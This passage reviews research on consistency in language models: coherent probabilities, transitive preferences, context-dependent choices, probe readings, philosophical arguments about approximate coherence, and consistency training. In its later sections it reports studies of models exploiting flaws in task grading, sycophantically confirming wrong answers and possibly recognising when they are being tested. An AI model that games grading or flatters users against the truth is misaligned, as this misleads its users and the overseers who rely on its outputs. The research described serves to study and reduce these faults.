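A fixed correction wouldn't repair most of this incoherence, because its size and direction varied from item to item. Claude Haiku 5.5's direct answers tended to be higher than its rebuilt ones, and Gemini's tended to be lower, but both tendencies were small. The mean gaps were at most 0.055 on invented problems that stated every probability. They were largest, at 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku, on claims made up of several linked parts, with the evidence described only in words such as "usually".

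Models that reasoned at greater length were not more coherent. The two most coherent models used about 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek used about 16,900. Within each model, the wordings that led to more reasoning produced neither larger nor smaller gaps.

Potash asked each question only once per wording, so the noise figure includes random variation from sampling. The persistent figure may also include some wording effects, because the three wordings were similar. Every question about what would follow if the newspaper were careful or careless said this had been learned "from a completely reliable check", so a model that reacted oddly to that phrase would appear persistently incoherent.

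### Why the gap predicts error

In every model, items with larger gaps tended to have larger errors in the direct answer, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because if the direct and rebuilt answers are 0.5 apart, at least one of them must be off by 0.25 or more. Even if the two answers' errors were independent, normally distributed and equally large on average, the rank correlation would be about 0.37.

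The gap is still useful for finding unreliable answers. Direct answers with a gap above 0.5 had 2.2 to 4.8 times the average error of those with a gap of at most 0.1, depending on the model. But the gap doesn't show which answer to trust. When it was above 0.5, the rebuilt answer was closer to the truth in 64% of cases for Gemini but only 28% for Haiku.

### One noisy ranking or several rankings

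Researchers often explain cycles in a model's preferences as noise around a single ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this explanation on seven open models. The models compared cities by population, isotopes by half-life, and jokes by funniness, and they chose which of two people a runaway car would hit. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared every pair in four wordings and both orders.

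The test uses a norm called strong stochastic transitivity. If a model chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it should choose A over C at least 80% of the time, because A is further ahead of C than B is. This norm holds whenever choices are based on one score per item plus random noise with the same distribution for every item.

Real answers can violate it by chance, so the researchers estimated how large the violations should be:

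1. They calculated how often each item won against all the others.
2. They fitted a curve for the chance that one item beats another, given the difference in their average win rates. The curve could have any shape as long as it never fell.
3. They simulated 1,000 sets of answers from this curve and measured the average violation in each.

The real violations were significantly larger than expected in nearly all combinations of model and task. They were still larger in separate analyses of each wording and order, so pooling different prompts doesn't explain the difference. Some differences were tiny, such as the 0.02 percentage points by which Qwen 3.6 35B's average violation exceeded the expected level on city populations. For OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas, the difference was about 9 points.

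Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ranking with noise can explain the choices, but their test assumes equal noise for every item. Mazeika and colleagues' model allows some outcomes to be noisier than others, so it can violate the norm, as in the earlier ladder example, where one step's utility was much less certain. Unequal noise of that kind can't explain full cycles, such as when GPT-OSS 20B usually chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

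A mixture of rankings can explain such a cycle. Suppose a model uses one of three rankings at random for each question: A-B-C, B-C-A or C-A-B. Each ranking is transitive, but two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. The model therefore makes each of these choices two-thirds of the time, and the combined preferences form a cycle. Voting theorists have long known that majority votes can produce the same result.

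Chawla and colleagues fitted mixtures of up to five rankings, with some probability that the model chooses at random. They used these to predict choices between pairs they had left out of the fit. In most cases, the mixtures predicted at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains on half-lives and car dilemmas. Human answers to the car dilemmas also looked like a mixture, in which a ranking that protected children and pregnant women had 59% of the weight and one that protected law-abiding, high-status people had 26%. Gemma 4 31B's answers to these dilemmas required only one ranking, which resembled the one that protected children. Its answers about jokes required about three.

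Several rankings don't necessarily represent several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers about city populations also required a mixture of rankings, even though only one ranking is right. Denver, the 19th-largest US city, came third in two of the model's rankings and 41st in the one with the most weight. The researchers call this structured confusion. They also warn that errors correlated across items could look like separate rankings.

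### A stricter test of moral rankings

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found less support for mixtures. They showed five models pairs of moral violations and asked which was worse. The violations covered seven principles, including fairness, loyalty and care for people's physical well-being. With six levels of severity and two orders of presentation, this produced 60 sets of 21 choices. The researchers read the models' preferences from the probabilities of the first token, "1" or "2":

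| Standard | Sets that met it |
|---|---|
| One ranking, followed at least 50% of the time on every pair | 36 of 60 |
| One ranking, followed at least 90% of the time on every pair | 8 of 60 |
| Some mixture of rankings | 13 of 60 |

The mixture standard demands most of decisive models. For any three options x, y and z, it requires

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1

A model that always chooses x over y and y over z, but chooses x over z only half the time, meets the 50% standard. It fails the mixture standard, which requires P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) to be at most 1, because its total is 1.5. If a model's pairwise choice probabilities among three options all lie between one-third and two-thirds, some mixture of consistent rankings fits them, even if the choices it makes more often form a cycle.

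These results don't contradict those of Chawla and colleagues, who found only that a mixture predicted better than a single ranking. Wasson and colleagues required the probabilities to fit a mixture exactly, and a mixture can fail that test while still being a good enough approximation to predict well.

Pooling answers also makes mixtures fit more easily, because averaging moves probabilities towards the middle. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models met both the 50% standard and the mixture standard. The averaged rankings looked sensible, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty the least bad, but for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the model's individual sets. Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixtures to answers pooled across wordings and orders, so some of the rankings in those mixtures may be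 specific to particular prompts.

In the moral test, swapping the order of the two violations in each pair changed the ranking, or which triples broke transitivity, in 26 of 30 combinations of model and severity. In one combination, physical harm fell from worst to sixth of seven in Grok's ranking. The moral content of the pairs stayed the same, so it can't justify these changes.

### Preferences in different contexts

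A change in the model's task is harder to dismiss as noise. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to make choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no stated task. The models wrote out their reasoning before choosing.

In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on traits such as "better vibes" and life expectancy. Switching the task significantly changed Llama 3.3 70B's choices in 37% of tests, compared with 10% for rewording and 5% for changing the temperature, which controls randomness.

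In another experiment, the models chose between 50 outcomes, such as receiving money, saving animals or averting a death in a particular part of the world. The overall order was stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But an average of 61% of outcomes per model changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing one death in six of seven world regions. It did so for none of the regions when it was writing a news article or a Reddit post, or had no stated task.

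The researchers also divided the utility of one outcome by that of another to get an exchange rate. For the median pair, the largest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. Part of that spread would exist even if context had no effect, because the largest of five noisy estimates always exceeds the smallest.

Leaving out the context doesn't avoid the problem. With no stated task, all five models favoured richer countries more than they did on average across contexts, and their rankings of outcomes were among the furthest from their rankings in other contexts. Tests such as the one by Mazeika and colleagues therefore measure preferences in one particular context.

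Some of these changes may be legitimate. A model writing a Reddit post may choose what suits its readers instead of stating a preference, and Trhlik and colleagues did not try to separate the two. This justification is weaker for questions of fact, yet in 31% of tests a change of context significantly altered which countries the models picked as more democratic or longer-lived.

### Which output counts as the model's belief

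An evaluator can score what a model writes, the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, or its internal states. Researchers read internal states with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity. These methods can give conflicting results. Li and colleagues found that Qwen3.8-27B's probabilities mostly summed to too little when taken from its first-word probabilities and too much when taken from its written answers. If the model has a single probability for each statement, at least one method measures it incorrectly. The written answers were also coarse, with 70% of them either 0.05 or 0.95.

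*XCOMPS* (2025) treats probes as the most direct evidence of what a model understands, and written answers as the most affected by prompting. But probes can depend on wording too. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) describes an honesty probe that was almost perfect on the original questions but scored between 0.52 and 0.59 on reworded ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

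A probe's readings can also reverse during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe to distinguish factual from non-factual answers in Gemma 3 27B. Telling the model that it was "opposite day" and giving it a few examples reversed the readings. The probe may therefore have detected the answer the model was expected to give, so the researchers retrained it with opposite-day examples. After a conversation in which an AI discussed its own consciousness, the retrained probe's readings still reversed for questions about that topic, such as whether the model has conscious experiences, but stayed about the same for basic science questions.

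The researchers suggest that the model was adopting a role prompted by the conversation. Replaying a script written by another model had a similar effect, while a science-fiction story labelled as fiction had a much weaker one. When the script showed two AIs arguing about whether they were conscious, the readings swung back and forth as the speaker changed.

Consistency norms apply to the beliefs of a single subject, so two characters in a play can contradict each other without either being irrational. If a model's roles are like characters, an evaluator should score each role separately, though a user who relies on several of them may still be misled. The evidence suggests that models are partly unified across roles and tasks. Answers about basic facts stayed stable in the role-play, and the broad ranking of outcomes stayed stable across tasks, but answers about contested subjects shifted.

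A model's beliefs also differ in how stable they are given its other beliefs. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) gives the example of a model that is equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden, which makes its belief about Oslo more fragile. The paper uses probes to estimate the probability of each belief given each of the other statements that the model didn't reject. The stability of a belief is the share of those statements that leave its probability above a threshold.

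In a test of 12 models on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, at most 0.21% of the probe readings for pairs of statements were exactly coherent, but most were close. To make the readings coherent, each probability in a typical model had to move by about 1.5 percentage points for cities and 6.2 for word meanings.

The researchers then paired beliefs of similar probability and had a simulated user challenge each one three times. In 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, the model's confidence in the less stable beliefs moved more on average, although the difference was clearly positive in only 11. So the probes gave some information about how the models would behave. But the stability scores depended on the type of probe, and the researchers don't treat the readings as the model's one true set of probabilities. High stability isn't always good, since a false belief can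 also resist correction.

### Competence and performance

Linguists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, how well someone uses it on a particular occasion. People who know English grammar still struggle with "The cheese the rat the cat chased ate was old", and a common explanation is limited working memory. Ku and colleagues apply the distinction to models that break rationality norms. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) lists possible reasons for a gap between competence and performance in language models, including extra demands of the task, limited computation and interference between internal processes.

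In one of Potash's items, DeepSeek V4-Pro had data on 300 batteries and had to estimate how likely a randomly chosen one was to keep most of its capacity if charged slowly. It answered 67.35%, the exact figure for the batteries that technicians had charged slowly, but those came disproportionately from the better production line. In separate questions, DeepSeek gave every number needed for the correct answer, 60.5%. It also answered the matching question about fast charging correctly, so it could do this kind of calculation but didn't do it for slow charging.

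*Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) questions whether the distinction applies to current models as it does to people. People's difficulty with nested sentences plausibly comes from limits on time and memory, but the paper argues that there is no reason to think more of either would change how a model handles them. Other tasks give better evidence for the distinction. GPT-OSS-120B became almost perfectly coherent about stock returns when Andrews and Sarkar asked all 14 questions together. Reasoning also greatly improved GPT-5.4-mini's consistency on Gu and Chen's reworded logic questions. In both cases, researchers identified a change that improved performance. Without such evidence, a claim of hidden competence could excuse any failure.

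*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns against drawing firm conclusions in either direction from a single test. A model without chatbot training may fail because it can't follow the answer format, even though its probabilities favour the right answer. Comparisons with people can also be unfair if only the people receive instructions and practice.

Wasson and colleagues treat transitivity as a minimum requirement for moral competence, because a model whose choices fit no ranking can't be choosing by how bad each violation is. But the models they tested had to answer in a single token without reasoning first, so a failure might reflect those conditions. Passing wouldn't prove moral competence either, since a model could rank the violations by something morally irrelevant.

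## Whether a better consistency score means better judgement

Suppose one model breaks fewer norms than another, even after an evaluator has ruled out noise and changes of context. Is it the better judge? This is a version of an older question about people. One answer from philosophy, called approximate coherence, is that an agent that can't be fully coherent should be as close to coherent as it can.

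### The case for approximate coherence

People can't be fully coherent, and probably neither can any model that answers questions about everything. A forecaster with opinions about elections, oil prices and economic growth would have to work out every logical link among them. Critics say that a standard nobody can meet is irrelevant to how anyone should think. The philosopher Lyle Zynda replied in 1996 that a machinist can't make a perfect cylinder on any lathe but still needs the specification for one, because rounder parts work better.

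The analogy holds only if nearly coherent beliefs also work better at something. Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel argued in 2017 that moving towards coherence can make beliefs more accurate. They measure incoherence by the distance between an agent's probabilities and the nearest coherent ones. For the model that gives a party a 60% chance of winning and a 60% chance of not winning, the nearest coherent answers are 50% and 50%. The table adds up the squared errors of the two answers, which gives twice the Brier score:

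| Winning, not winning | Incoherence (squared distance) | Error if the party wins | Error if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 60% | 0.020 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 55%, 55% | 0.005 | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| 50%, 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90%, 10% | 0 | 0.02 | 1.62 |
| 90%, 15% | 0.001 | 0.03 | 1.53 |

Moving from 60% and 60% to 50% and 50% lowers the error from 0.52 to 0.50 whoever wins, and moving only halfway also lowers it. De Bona and Staffel proved that, in general, every step along the straight line to the nearest coherent answers reduces both the incoherence and the error, whatever happens. The proof covers the Brier score and many other strictly proper scoring rules, under which a forecaster expects to do best by stating its real probabilities. Staffel adds that the same steps reduce the loss from a Dutch book. In this example, the total-stake score falls from 0.10 to 0.05 halfway and to zero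 at the end.

Other ways of making the answers coherent don't guarantee a lower error. Answers of 90% and 10% are just as coherent as 50% and 50%, but they raise the error to 1.62 if the party loses. Coherent answers are certain to have a lower error than 60% and 60% only if they put the party's chance of winning between about 49% and 51%. An evaluator who knows only that a model has become coherent therefore can't tell whether its forecasts have improved.

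The proof also doesn't rank most pairs of incoherent models. A model that answers 90% and 15% is closer to coherence than one that answers 60% and 60%, but its error is about three times as large if the party loses. Inferring coherence from accuracy is more reliable, since Staffel shows that if one set of answers is certain to be more accurate than another, it is also less incoherent.

For every set of answers, De Bona and Staffel's measure equals the largest guaranteed improvement in accuracy that a model could have made by changing its answers. For 60% and 60%, that is 0.02, because moving to 50% and 50% cuts the error by 0.02 in either case and no other change guarantees a larger cut. For 90% and 15%, it is about 0.001, so the second model misses a smaller guaranteed improvement.

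We can conclude that the second model is better in some respect only if we also assume that passing up a smaller sure gain is a smaller fault. This assumption has some appeal, since turning down a free $90 seems a worse choice than turning down a free $1. But the person who turns down $1 may still end up with less money than the person who turns down $90, and philosophers have no conclusive argument for or against the assumption.

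### Coherent answers that guide action badly

An agent often knows more than the fact that its answers conflict. Konek, in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, uses a case from Easwaran and Fitelson about a man named Joshua, who knows that a coin has a 20% chance of landing heads. Joshua gives heads a probability of 20%, but he also gives tails 20%. The nearest coherent answers are 50% and 50%, yet his evidence supports 20% and 80%. The table gives the average error to expect from such a coin:

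| Heads, tails | Total-stake score | Expected error |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, 20% | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| 35%, 35% (halfway to 50%, 50%) | 0.15 | 0.545 |
| 20%, 50% (halfway to 20%, 80%) | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| 50%, 50% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 20%, 80% | 0 | 0.32 |

The two halfway points are equally open to a Dutch book, but one has a much lower expected error than the other, and lower even than the fully coherent 50% and 50%. The philosopher James Joyce, discussing the same case, compares the nearest coherent answers to the climate of northern Manitoba, which we can call better than Antarctica's without recommending it.

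Becoming coherent can also make decisions worse. Suppose Joshua has to choose between two bets on a coin that has a 20% chance of landing heads. The first pays $3 on heads and $4 on tails, for an average of $3.80. The second loses $1 on heads and pays $6 on tails, for an average of $4.60. The second bet is better whenever the chance of heads is below one in three. If Joshua relies on his 20% for heads, he correctly chooses the second bet, but if he relies on his 20% for tails, he chooses the first. Once he has moved both probabilities to 50%, nobody can run a Dutch book against him, but he always chooses the first bet, which is worse.

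Konek concludes that an agent open to a Dutch book could certainly have had probabilities that guide action better, but that the size of its loss doesn't measure how well its current probabilities guide action. Conspiracy theorists and expert forecasters can be equally coherent. He proposes measuring practical value by how far an agent's choices fall short of the best available ones, averaged over the decisions it might face.

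This measure is a strictly proper scoring rule, so much of Staffel's argument still holds. Konek proves that, for an event and its opposite, some small step towards coherence is certain to improve both accuracy and decisions, provided that the rules for scoring the two are similar enough. The Brier and logarithmic scores meet this condition, but the logarithmic score and the spherical score, another common rule, do not. With that second pair, if an agent gives 90% to an event and 20% to its opposite, no single step is certain to improve both accuracy and decisions.

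Staffel suggests moving to the nearest coherent answers when an agent has no information about which answer is wrong, and doesn't offer this as general advice on changing one's mind. An evaluator without an answer key lacks that information, but the model often has some. Yuan and colleagues got most of their improvement in accuracy by letting a model read the reasoning behind the conflicting forecasts, which plays the same role as Joshua's knowledge of the coin.

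### When new evidence reverses the ranking

In *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, Babic argues that a ranking by incoherence can depend on chance. In his example, two agents, A and B, are unsure of θ, the chance that a coin lands tails. Each spreads its belief over all values of θ from 0 to 1. A's belief in each value is 1/(1 − θ) and B's is 1/√(θ(1 − θ)). A coherent spread adds up to 1, but A's total is infinite and B's is about 3.14, so B is less incoherent.

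The agents then toss the coin once. Each multiplies its belief in every value by the probability of the result according to that value, which is θ for tails and 1 − θ for heads:

| | A's total | B's total | Less incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | Infinite | 3.14 | B |
| After tails | Infinite | 1.57 | B |
| After heads | 1 | 1.57 | A |

If the coin lands heads, A becomes perfectly coherent and overtakes B. Both agents responded to the evidence in the same way and neither controlled the coin, so Babic thinks the result shouldn't affect which one we judge more rational.

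One objection is that Bayes' rule has another step, dividing by the overall probability of the evidence, which brings any finite total back to 1. Without that step, even a coherent agent would look incoherent, since one that started with an even spread and saw heads would have a total of 0.5. Babic replies that dividing would erase the incoherence that De Bona and Staffel want to measure. If agents divide, he says, all that matters is whether the total is finite, and degrees of incoherence become irrelevant.

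He criticizes the argument from accuracy but finds the Dutch book argument compelling. An evaluator of language models also doesn't have to decide how an incoherent agent should update, because they can ask the model for new probabilities after giving it the evidence. But the example is a reason to compare models after many different pieces of evidence, since a ranking based on one may change after another.

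### Incoherent shortcuts that work

De Bona and Staffel's theorem compares finished sets of probabilities and ignores the work of producing them. *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* argues that agents with limited time and memory often have to choose between methods that give coherent answers and methods that give good ones. One example is a buyer choosing between three cars with automatic transmissions:

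| Car | Price | Safety rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | $19,000 | 4 stars |
| B | $18,600 | 2.5 stars |
| C | $17,800 | 1 star |

A buyer who always takes the cheapest automatic car has transitive preferences, but will accept a much less safe car to save a few dollars. A more sensible buyer chooses the safer car when prices differ by less than $1,000, and the cheaper car otherwise. This buyer prefers A to B and B to C, because the prices in each pair are close and the first car is safer. But C is $1,200 cheaper than A, so the buyer also prefers C to A, which makes the preferences cyclic.

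The same thing can happen with judgements of fact. Someone guessing which of two cities is larger might rely on the single best clue that separates them, such as which one is a national capital. Waiting until one city is two clues ahead gives some protection against a misleading first clue, but it can also produce a cycle like the car buyer's, in which no city comes out as the largest.

Switching between methods has a similar effect. A shopper who thinks hard about which breakfast cereal to buy, then buys the same brand out of habit until it is time to reconsider, may suddenly change brands although nothing about the cereals has changed since last week. Another shopper, who always buys the highest-quality cereal, stays consistent even as the boxes shrink and the price rises, and ends up with the worse deal. Similarly, an organism that does little with information has few opportunities to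 contradict itself. The paper connects this pattern with research suggesting that animals are often more coherent than people, and that nobody has credibly documented incoherence in plants.

These examples illustrate the trade-off, but the paper doesn't measure how common it is. A defender of coherence could point out that the car buyer would do better still by weighing price and safety together every time, but the paper argues that considering everything every time is often too demanding. Language models face a similar limit. Seeing related questions together can make their answers coherent, but no single query can include everything users might ask.

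If the trade-off between coherence and accuracy is real, anyone who thinks limited agents should be as coherent as possible has to explain why coherence justifies the lost accuracy. Those who treat coherence as one goal among several have to say how much accuracy they would give up for it.

### Whether incoherence costs people anything

If incoherence does serious harm, people who violate consistency norms should be worse off in some way. Hal Arkes, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig looked for such harm in a 2016 review, *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, and found little evidence of it.

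The textbook example of how a preference cycle can cost someone money is the money pump. A trader could charge the car buyer a small fee to swap C for B, another to swap B for A, and another to swap A for C. The buyer would end up with the original car and less money. But this only works if a trader discovers the cycle and the buyer keeps paying without noticing it, and most people would notice quickly.

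A lack of evidence doesn't show that incoherence is harmless, though. The harm may be spread across many slightly worse decisions, which are much harder to detect than one ruinous series of trades. Incoherence also reduces accuracy, whether or not anyone bets. The forecaster that answers 60% and 60% could have reduced its error by 0.02 without learning anything about the election.

People's defences against exploitation may also fail for language models. Someone who has lost money twice becomes suspicious, but a model that starts every conversation afresh can make the same bad trade thousands of times. Andrews reports that Chadwick and colleagues (2025) found that Dutch books and money pumps can directly exploit models' incoherent probabilities and intransitive preferences.

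### Perfect scores from a false picture

A model can be immune to every Dutch book and money pump and still judge badly. The simplest example is a dogmatic model, like the forecaster who is certain of rain every day. Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of zero, so evidence can't change the beliefs it is certain of. Because those beliefs stay the same, the model also passes the test for predictable drift.

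A model's probabilities can also look reasonably uncertain while all resting on the same false assumption. Suppose a weather model treats every town as if it were in the Sahara. It gives rain a 2% chance and dry weather 98%, and calculates every other probability from the same desert climate. It would pass all ten checks that Paleka and colleagues used. In a town where it rains on half of all days, its Brier score would be 0.48. A forecaster who always gave 60% to rain and 60% to dry weather would fail the negation check but get a better score, 0.26.

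If all of a model's answers follow from the same false beliefs, more consistency checks won't expose the error. To find it, the evaluator must compare some answers with actual outcomes or ask some questions with known answers.

Coherence rules out some bad reasoning. A conspiracy theorist can't coherently treat both an official denial and the absence of one as making the plot more likely, because their current probability has to equal the average of the probabilities they might hold afterwards, weighted by how likely each outcome is. But the theorist can coherently start out 99% sure of the plot and consider a denial equally likely whether or not the plot exists, in which case a denial leaves them 99% sure.

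The correlations between consistency and accuracy reported earlier come from models that nobody had trained to be perfectly consistent. The relationship could disappear if developers start training for consistency itself, since the desert model would get a perfect consistency score.

### Training models to be consistent

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should nevertheless train for consistency. Ordinary training scores each answer separately, so it can miss problems such as sycophancy, where every answer looks reasonable until someone compares the replies given to users with different opinions. They propose scoring answers in groups, using a function φ that is 0 if the answers are consistent and −1 if they aren't. In one version, training maximises

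score on ordinary training tasks + λ × average value of φ

where λ sets the weight given to consistency. The same approach covers paraphrases, logical implications and a model's descriptions of itself. For example, a model that says it gets about 70% of mathematics questions right should actually do so.

Without the first term, φ would reward a model that never commits itself to anything, because such a model never contradicts itself. Pres and colleagues therefore recommend training for consistency alongside other goals, such as helpfulness, or adding it afterwards while limiting how far the model can drift. They leave open how much ability the model might lose, and suggest that reliable explanations of its own behaviour could be worth some loss of accuracy. They also discuss the worry that strong pressure for consistency could give a model a stable picture of itself, which might help it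 recognise when people are testing it. Their case rests on argument, which doesn't establish that consistency and accuracy rise together.

Some experiments show consistency and judgement improving together. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) trained models to ignore a user's suggestion of a wrong answer, using the model's own response to the same question without the suggestion as the target. Sycophancy fell, and scores on the general knowledge test MMLU held steady or improved. Two Gemma models with 27 billion parameters gained about two standard errors. Another method, which made the model's internal activity similar with and without the suggestion, also raised accuracy slightly, even though it didn't train on any answers.

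This kind of training relies on the model's usual answer being a good one. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and developers train a model to give the one it reaches more often in three independent attempts. If each attempt has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 65% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, the majority is right 35% of the time. The model becomes more consistent in both cases, but less accurate in the second.

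Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, deliberately gave open models one of four faults, then applied seven kinds of consistency training. To produce sycophancy, they trained models on conversations in which users asked them to confirm correct answers about greatest common divisors. The models then tended to confirm wrong answers too, such as that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8 (it is 6).

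| Fault | Runs in which consistency training reduced it |
|---|---|
| Broad harmful behaviour learned from narrow examples of bad advice | 72% |
| Exploiting flaws in how tasks are graded | 63% |
| Relying on misleading clues in restaurant reviews | 50% |
| Sycophancy | 25% |

Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy grew because it was already consistent. The models praised and confirmed wrong answers in much the same way each time, while their attempts to exploit the grading varied widely. A sycophantic model's own answers are also poor training targets, which helps explain why the earlier experiment, on ordinary models, went better. Among Llama 3.1 models, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 percentage points in the versions without chatbot training and hardly changed in the versions with it.

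For comparison, the researchers also trained each model on one of its own answers to each question, without selecting for consistency. The first two faults in the table fell about as often as with selection, but sycophancy didn't rise. Retraining on self-generated answers may explain much of the improvement, while the selection step seems to have made sycophancy worse. The researchers created all of these faults artificially, so faults that arise in ordinary training might respond differently.

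Repairing exploitable answers has a similar limitation. Reversing any one of the car buyer's three preferences would stop the money pump, but the buyer's favourite car depends on which one is reversed. Reversing the preference for C over A makes A the favourite, reversing A over B makes it B, and reversing B over C makes it C, the least safe car. Dragonevskiy proposes using the bettor's guaranteed profit as a training objective. This has the same limitation because every coherent set of probabilities reduces that profit to zero.

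Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts for consistency under negation. Four rounds reduced the share of negation pairs that failed from 43% to 9%, but the forecasts became less accurate by Brier score. The failure rate on paraphrases rose from 27% to 36% before falling to 17%.

Training for accuracy has a firmer connection to consistency, because correct probabilities are always coherent. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* used questions from news articles with short answers, such as names and places. The training didn't target consistency, but it lowered consistency violations on average. Negation violations rose, so a model can learn to forecast without becoming more consistent in every respect.

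Yuan and colleagues gave roughly equal weight in training to accuracy, consistency and staying close to the original forecasts, and both accuracy and consistency improved. By contrast, Platt scaling, a standard correction for over- or underconfidence, increased violations of the sum-to-one norms by 28% and made the forecasts slightly less accurate. The accuracy part of their training used only the original questions, because they didn't have outcomes for most of the related questions they had generated. In such a set-up, training for consistency can extend what the model learns from known outcomes to related questions whose outcomes are unknown.

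## Disputes over which norm is the right ideal

Training a model to obey a norm makes sense only if breaking the norm is a mistake. Psychologists and philosophers have argued for decades about whether people who break the rules of logic and probability are irrational, and much of that argument applies to language models.

### The quarrel over human irrationality

In the 1970s, Kahneman, Tversky and other psychologists reported that ordinary people make systematic errors of reasoning. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen replied in *Can human irrationality be experimentally demonstrated?* (1981) that no experiment could show people to be irrational in their basic abilities. He argued that we accept a rule of reasoning because it fits what ordinary people find convincing when they think carefully, so their intuitions can't be wrong in general. In his view, an apparent error must be a slip, a gap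 in education or a sign that the experimenter used the wrong rule.

Critics object that even after careful thought, people might endorse a bad rule, such as the rule that a coin is "due" to land heads after a run of tails. Cohen's defence also doesn't apply to language models, because nobody derives the rules of reasoning from the arguments that models rate as convincing.

Gigerenzer (1996), in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, argued that researchers choose a rule of probability and then ignore what the question means to the people answering it. In the Linda problem, most people rate "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller". But "probable" can mean "plausible" in ordinary English, and "and" doesn't always mean what it means in logic. Gigerenzer cited studies in which 20% to 50% of people took "bank teller" to imply that Linda was not a feminist,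 and 10% to 20% read the longer option as "if she is a bank teller, she is a feminist".

Some invented numbers show how much depends on the reading. Suppose there is a 4% chance that Linda is a feminist bank teller and a 1% chance that she is a bank teller but not a feminist:

| Reading | Shorter option | Longer option | Is it an error to rate the longer option higher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 5% | 4% | Yes |
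| "Bank teller" means "bank teller but not a feminist" | 1% | 4% | No |
| The longer option means "if a bank teller, then a feminist" | 5% | 80% | No |

Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, replied that the conjunction rule is little more than logic, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. They also noted that most people would rather bet that Linda was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller, and that most made the same kind of mistake in a dice game with real payoffs. Reading "probable" as "plausible" is unlikely to explain these choices, because a bet on the narrower event can never win when a bet on the broader one loses.

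Gigerenzer also objected that some statisticians apply probability only to repeated events, not to a single fact about Linda. Kahneman and Tversky called this "normative agnosticism" and asked whether it would then be no mistake to give a probability of 99% to both an event and its opposite. *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky* defends a milder interpretation of his view, that norms for single events may exist but researchers have assumed them without argument.

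Both sides accept that people do better when they estimate counts instead of percentages. In a question about a health survey, 65% of people broke the rule when estimating percentages, but 25% did when estimating how many of 100 men fitted each description. Kahneman and Tversky thought that counting helps people notice that one group contains the other. To test this, they asked separate groups of students about 1,000 women like Linda. The median estimate was 13–20 for bank tellers and more than 50 for feminist bank tellers. When each student estimated both numbers, 64% obeyed the rule.

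Gigerenzer replied that nobody in the separate groups had contradicted themselves, because nobody had answered both questions. Kahneman and Tversky compared this argument to saying that a randomised trial cannot show that one drug is more effective than another because no patient took both.

Gigerenzer's reply is weaker for language models because the same model answers all the related questions, even when evaluators put them in separate conversations, as they often do. Separate conversations also rule out the innocent explanation that the model read "bank teller" as "bank teller but not a feminist", since a model that never sees the feminist option has no contrast to prompt that reading.

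### Four ways to contest a diagnosis

Crupi and Girotto (2014), in *From is to ought, and back*, point out that a charge of irrationality depends on four claims. A critic can deny any of them:

| Dispute | What the critic denies | Example from a model test |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitration | A rational agent has to obey the theory | A preference test fails a model for declining to rank two options |
| Data mismatch | The formal version of the problem matches the one the subject was solving | A logic test assumes one meaning of "all" |
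| Response mismatch | The formal version of the answer matches what the subject meant | A probability test treats the chance that a reply begins with "yes" as the model's confidence |
| Norm misapplication | The answer really conflicts with the theory | A test for predictable drift flags a model that followed Bayes' rule |

The debate over the selection task, a classic reasoning experiment, centres on data mismatch. People see four cards marked A, C, 4 and 7 and must test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. By textbook logic, they should turn over A and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number breaks the rule. Many choose 4 instead of 7. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued that people treat the cards as a sample from a larger deck in which vowels and even numbers are rare, and take the rule to mean that vowels usually go with even numbers.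 On that reading, turning over the 4 can be sensible.

A model can face a similar ambiguity. Suppose a logic test states that all the guests at a party are vegetarians and asks whether some of them are. In modern logic, the statement is true even if there are no guests, so the correct answer is "cannot be determined". In conversation, the answer is plainly yes. The evaluator needs to specify the convention before marking either answer wrong.

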